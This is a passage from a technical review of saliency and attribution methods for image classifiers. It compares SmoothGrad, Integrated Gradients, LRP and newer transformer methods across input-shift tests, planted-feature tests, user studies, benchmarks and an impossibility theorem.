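Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether saliency maps change under an input shift that does not affect the prediction. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. If a unit computes w·x + b, changing its bias to b − w·m exactly cancels a shift of m. The two networks therefore have the same weights, scores and gradients for corresponding images.

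The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, and so did their smoothed versions. Gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks, with or without smoothing. SmoothGrad behaves like the method it averages because adding the same noise to both images preserves the shift between them.

For example, suppose a model with one feature has the score 2x and the input is x = 0.5. After a shift of −1, the input is −0.5 and the equivalent model has the score 2(x + 1). The gradient and the SmoothGrad value are 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also changes from 1 to −1. It stays at 1 if the baseline is black in both cases (0 before the shift and −1 after it).

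A black baseline does not always make Integrated Gradients reliable. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the images by a faint drawing of a cat, with values limited to ±0.3, and the cat appeared in the Integrated Gradients map of a digit. They consider such maps misleading.

But a different attribution isn't necessarily wrong. Zero means black for the first network and white for the second, so a zero baseline compares the digit with two different images. If the user shifts the baseline by the same amount as the input, the difference between them stays the same, and so do the Integrated Gradients attributions. This also holds for the cat drawing. The test therefore shows that a baseline has to change with the preprocessing. Plain SmoothGrad avoids this problem because it has no baseline.

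### Planted features

Researchers can also build test images in which they know where the class information is. In tests by Bykov and colleagues, SmoothGrad located the planted digit better than the plain gradient did. In tests by Kim and colleagues, however, it still highlighted the uninformative corner patches.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a more demanding test, with images that can contain both a digit and a shape. One network is trained to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A correct map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Plain and guided backpropagation both did this, so their maps depended on the task and not just on the visible objects.

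Such tests establish which pixels determine the label, but as the corner patches illustrate, a network may also be sensitive to others.

### Human users

An explanation can also be judged by whether it helps people. In an experiment by Arora and colleagues, summarised by Galinkin, participants edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification. LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help them, but a linear model trained to imitate the language model's predictions did. The linear model's weights describe the language model's behaviour across many reviews instead of one.

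Trust ratings are less informative. According to Galinkin, people tend to believe an algorithm even when its explanations are wrong or random, and data scientists over-rely on tools such as SHAP. Similarly, the trust ratings described in the previous section rose with cleaner maps even though the networks made more mistakes.

None of these studies tests whether SmoothGrad helps people predict or correct a network's behaviour. An experiment could test this by showing participants the same network predictions with plain, smoothed and random maps, and measuring how often they correctly predict the effect of an edit to the image.

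### Benchmarks on vision transformers

Most early tests used convolutional networks. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and combine information across them through attention. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) compared SmoothGrad with newer methods on four vision transformers.

DAVE averages over noisy copies as SmoothGrad does, but it first removes part of the gradient. Many layers multiply their input by a factor that itself depends on the input. For a single value, the output is a(x)·x, and its derivative is

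a(x) + a′(x)·x.

DAVE keeps the first term, which is the factor the layer applies to this input, and drops the second, which comes from how that factor changes with the input. If the factor is a(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x), the first term always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, while the second swings between −10 and 10 near x = 1. For an ordinary ReLU, the factor is 0 or 1 and the second term is zero away from the kink, so DAVE's decomposition matters mainly for attention, normalisation and smooth activations.

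DAVE also rotates the copies by up to 20° in either direction, then rotates the resulting maps back before averaging them. The borders between patches create a grid pattern in the maps that is much the same for every image, so averaging over pixel noise cannot remove it. Rotation moves the grid relative to the image, so averaging the realigned maps weakens the pattern. Finally, DAVE multiplies the average by the input.

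Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (*What Pixels Are Enough?*, 2026) added two tests based on removing pixels and their own method, SEAMS, which searches for a small mask that preserves the network's output when other content replaces the rest of the image. The table combines results from both studies. The first number in each cell is for the transformer ViT-B/16 and the second is for DeiT-III-B/16. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, and LeGrad combines gradients with respect to the attention maps of several layers.

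| Method | Localisation (%) | Deletion | Top 10% kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7 / 30.0 | 41.7 / 28.3 | 27.5 / 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 / 31.5 | 40.2 / 45.1 | 14.3 / 13.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 / 31.7 | 54.0 / 44.7 | 51.0 / 49.6 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 / 53.8 | 54.8 / 46.1 | 54.8 / 50.6 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 / 34.6 | 56.4 / 63.4 | 26.0 / 27.3 |
| DAVE | 60.2 / 65.8 | 61.9 / 62.1 | 56.4 / 58.9 |
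| SEAMS | | 68.1 / 71.6 | 74.2 / 76.3 |

Higher values are better in every column. Wróbel and colleagues describe the localisation score as a measure of whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. For the deletion score, Trędowicz and colleagues removed pixels from the least to the most relevant and averaged the class probability over the removal steps. The last column gives the class probability when only the top 10% of pixels remain and ROAD's method fills in the rest.

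SmoothGrad is close to gradient times input in localisation and has the lowest score of all methods in the last column. Its localisation was also within 0.2 points of gradient times input on the other two transformers in the DAVE study. Smoothing helped more in B-cos transformers, which are designed so that their weights line up with the input. SmoothGrad raised their localisation from about 55% to 60–61%, but the networks' built-in explanations reached 80–88%.

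These comparisons support SmoothGrad's low ranking more strongly than they support the winners' high rankings. Both teams tested their own method, and the two papers have an author in common. SEAMS searches for pixels that preserve the output, which is nearly what the last column measures. It scored higher on this test with 50 search steps (79.6%) than with 500 (73.1%). Trędowicz and colleagues attribute this to longer searches producing sparser masks that rank fewer pixels. SEAMS also took about 49 seconds per image in the main comparison.

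Neither study reports scores for SmoothGrad on an ordinary convolutional network. The results for transformers may not carry over, because different architectures can rely on different pixels. For the same images, SEAMS masks from a transformer and from the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny had a correlation of only about 0.3, while masks from repeated searches on the same network had a correlation of at least 0.83.

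### Why rankings disagree

The ranking of the methods changes within a single table. LeGrad clearly beats Integrated Gradients in deletion on DeiT-III, but Integrated Gradients is far ahead when only the top 10% of pixels remain. The maps also differ. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

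The local function approximation view of Han and colleagues (2022) offers an explanation. It treats many attribution methods as ways of fitting a simple function to the class score around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in the loss, or measure of error, that they minimise. SmoothGrad fits a single gradient w to the gradients of all noisy copies by minimising

E‖∇f(x + ε) − w‖².

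This loss equals the squared distance between w and the expected SmoothGrad map, plus the sum of VarGrad over all features. The best w is therefore the expected SmoothGrad map, and the remaining loss is the total VarGrad. Continuous LIME uses the same neighbourhood but fits the scores instead of the gradients, and it gives the same result for ordinary networks. As the noise shrinks to zero, the result approaches the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients minimises a similar loss over points on the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, after multiplying each gradient by x − x′. Guided backpropagation does not fit this scheme directly, because it alters the gradient at every ReLU.

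The score f(x₁, x₂) = 3·min(x₁, 1) + x₂ shows how much the neighbourhood matters. The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| Method | Neighbourhood | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Infinitely close to the input | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.4 | Gaussian cloud around the input | 0.02 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Line from the baseline to the input | 3 | 1 |
| Occlusion | One feature reset at a time | 3 | 1 |

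Small changes to x₁ have no effect on the score, but removing it costs 3 points. Both rankings are correct for their own neighbourhood.

Each test, like each saliency method, depends on the classifier's behaviour in a particular neighbourhood of the input. Deletion tests replace many pixels with distant values, which suits methods that measure contributions relative to a baseline. Infidelity with Gaussian perturbations is lowest for SmoothGrad at the same noise level, as the previous section showed. SmoothGrad can therefore outperform other methods on one test but not the other. For choosing a method to answer a practical question, the most useful test is one whose changes to the input resemble those the question is about.

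### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved an impossibility theorem for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two scores equal the sum of its attributions for each score. If the class of possible models is rich enough, a user who relies on such a method to infer how a model behaves near an input may do no better than guessing.

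An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first score is x. The second rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also equals 1 at the input. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both scores, although a small increase in x raises the first and lowers the second. Suppose a user sees the attribution of 1 and is asked whether the score rises or falls when x increases slightly. If the user answers "rises" with probability p, the answer is correct with probability p for the first score and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user guessed without seeing the attribution.

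The difference between the two scores is a bump that is zero at both the baseline and the input. Adding it to the score of a larger network leaves every Integrated Gradients attribution unchanged, because the method is linear and gives the bump an attribution of zero. ReLU networks can represent such bumps. Integrated Gradients therefore meets the theorem's assumptions, as does SHAP.

SmoothGrad is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. With σ = 0.1, it gives 1 for the first score and −0.94 for the second, which correctly shows that the first rises and the second falls. But it misses changes much narrower than the noise, such as the ripple from the first section.

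The theorem describes the worst case over a large class of models, and a trained network may not have such a bump near a typical image. Sarpong and Commey take it to show that disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable. The example limits what a single method can reveal, but it does not compare two methods, so it does not establish that they must disagree.

### Results by method and test

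The table summarises the evidence. A blank cell means the studies discussed here provide no sound result. "By derivation" marks results that follow from a method's definition rather than from an experiment.

| Method | Random weights or labels | Remove and retrain | Constant shift of the input | Planted features | Human users | Vision transformers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Worse than random | Unchanged | Finds the relevant object, but also marks an uninformative patch | | |
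| SmoothGrad | Map changes with the labels | Worse than random | Unchanged | Better localisation than the plain gradient, but also marks an uninformative patch | | Near the bottom in localisation, last with 10% of pixels kept |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | | Far better than random, though the test favours blurry maps | Unchanged (by derivation) | | | |
| VarGrad | | Far better than random, though the test favours blurry maps | Unchanged (by derivation) | | | |
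| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Worse than random | Depends on the baseline | | No help in editing reviews | Weak in localisation, much better than SmoothGrad with 10% of pixels kept |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails the original weight test, passes with two objects | Worse than random | Unchanged | Finds the relevant object | | |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Strong on CIFAR-10, though the test favours blurry maps | | | | |
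| LRP | z⁺-rule can ignore the last layer | | Changes with a zero reference | z⁺-rule finds the objects in CLEVR-XAI | | AttnLRP well ahead of SmoothGrad in localisation and with 10% of pixels kept |
| Occlusion | | | Depends on the replacement value (by derivation) | | | |
| LIME | | | | | No help in editing reviews | |
| SHAP | | Weak on CIFAR-10 (DeepSHAP, a version for neural networks) | | | Data scientists over-rely on it | |
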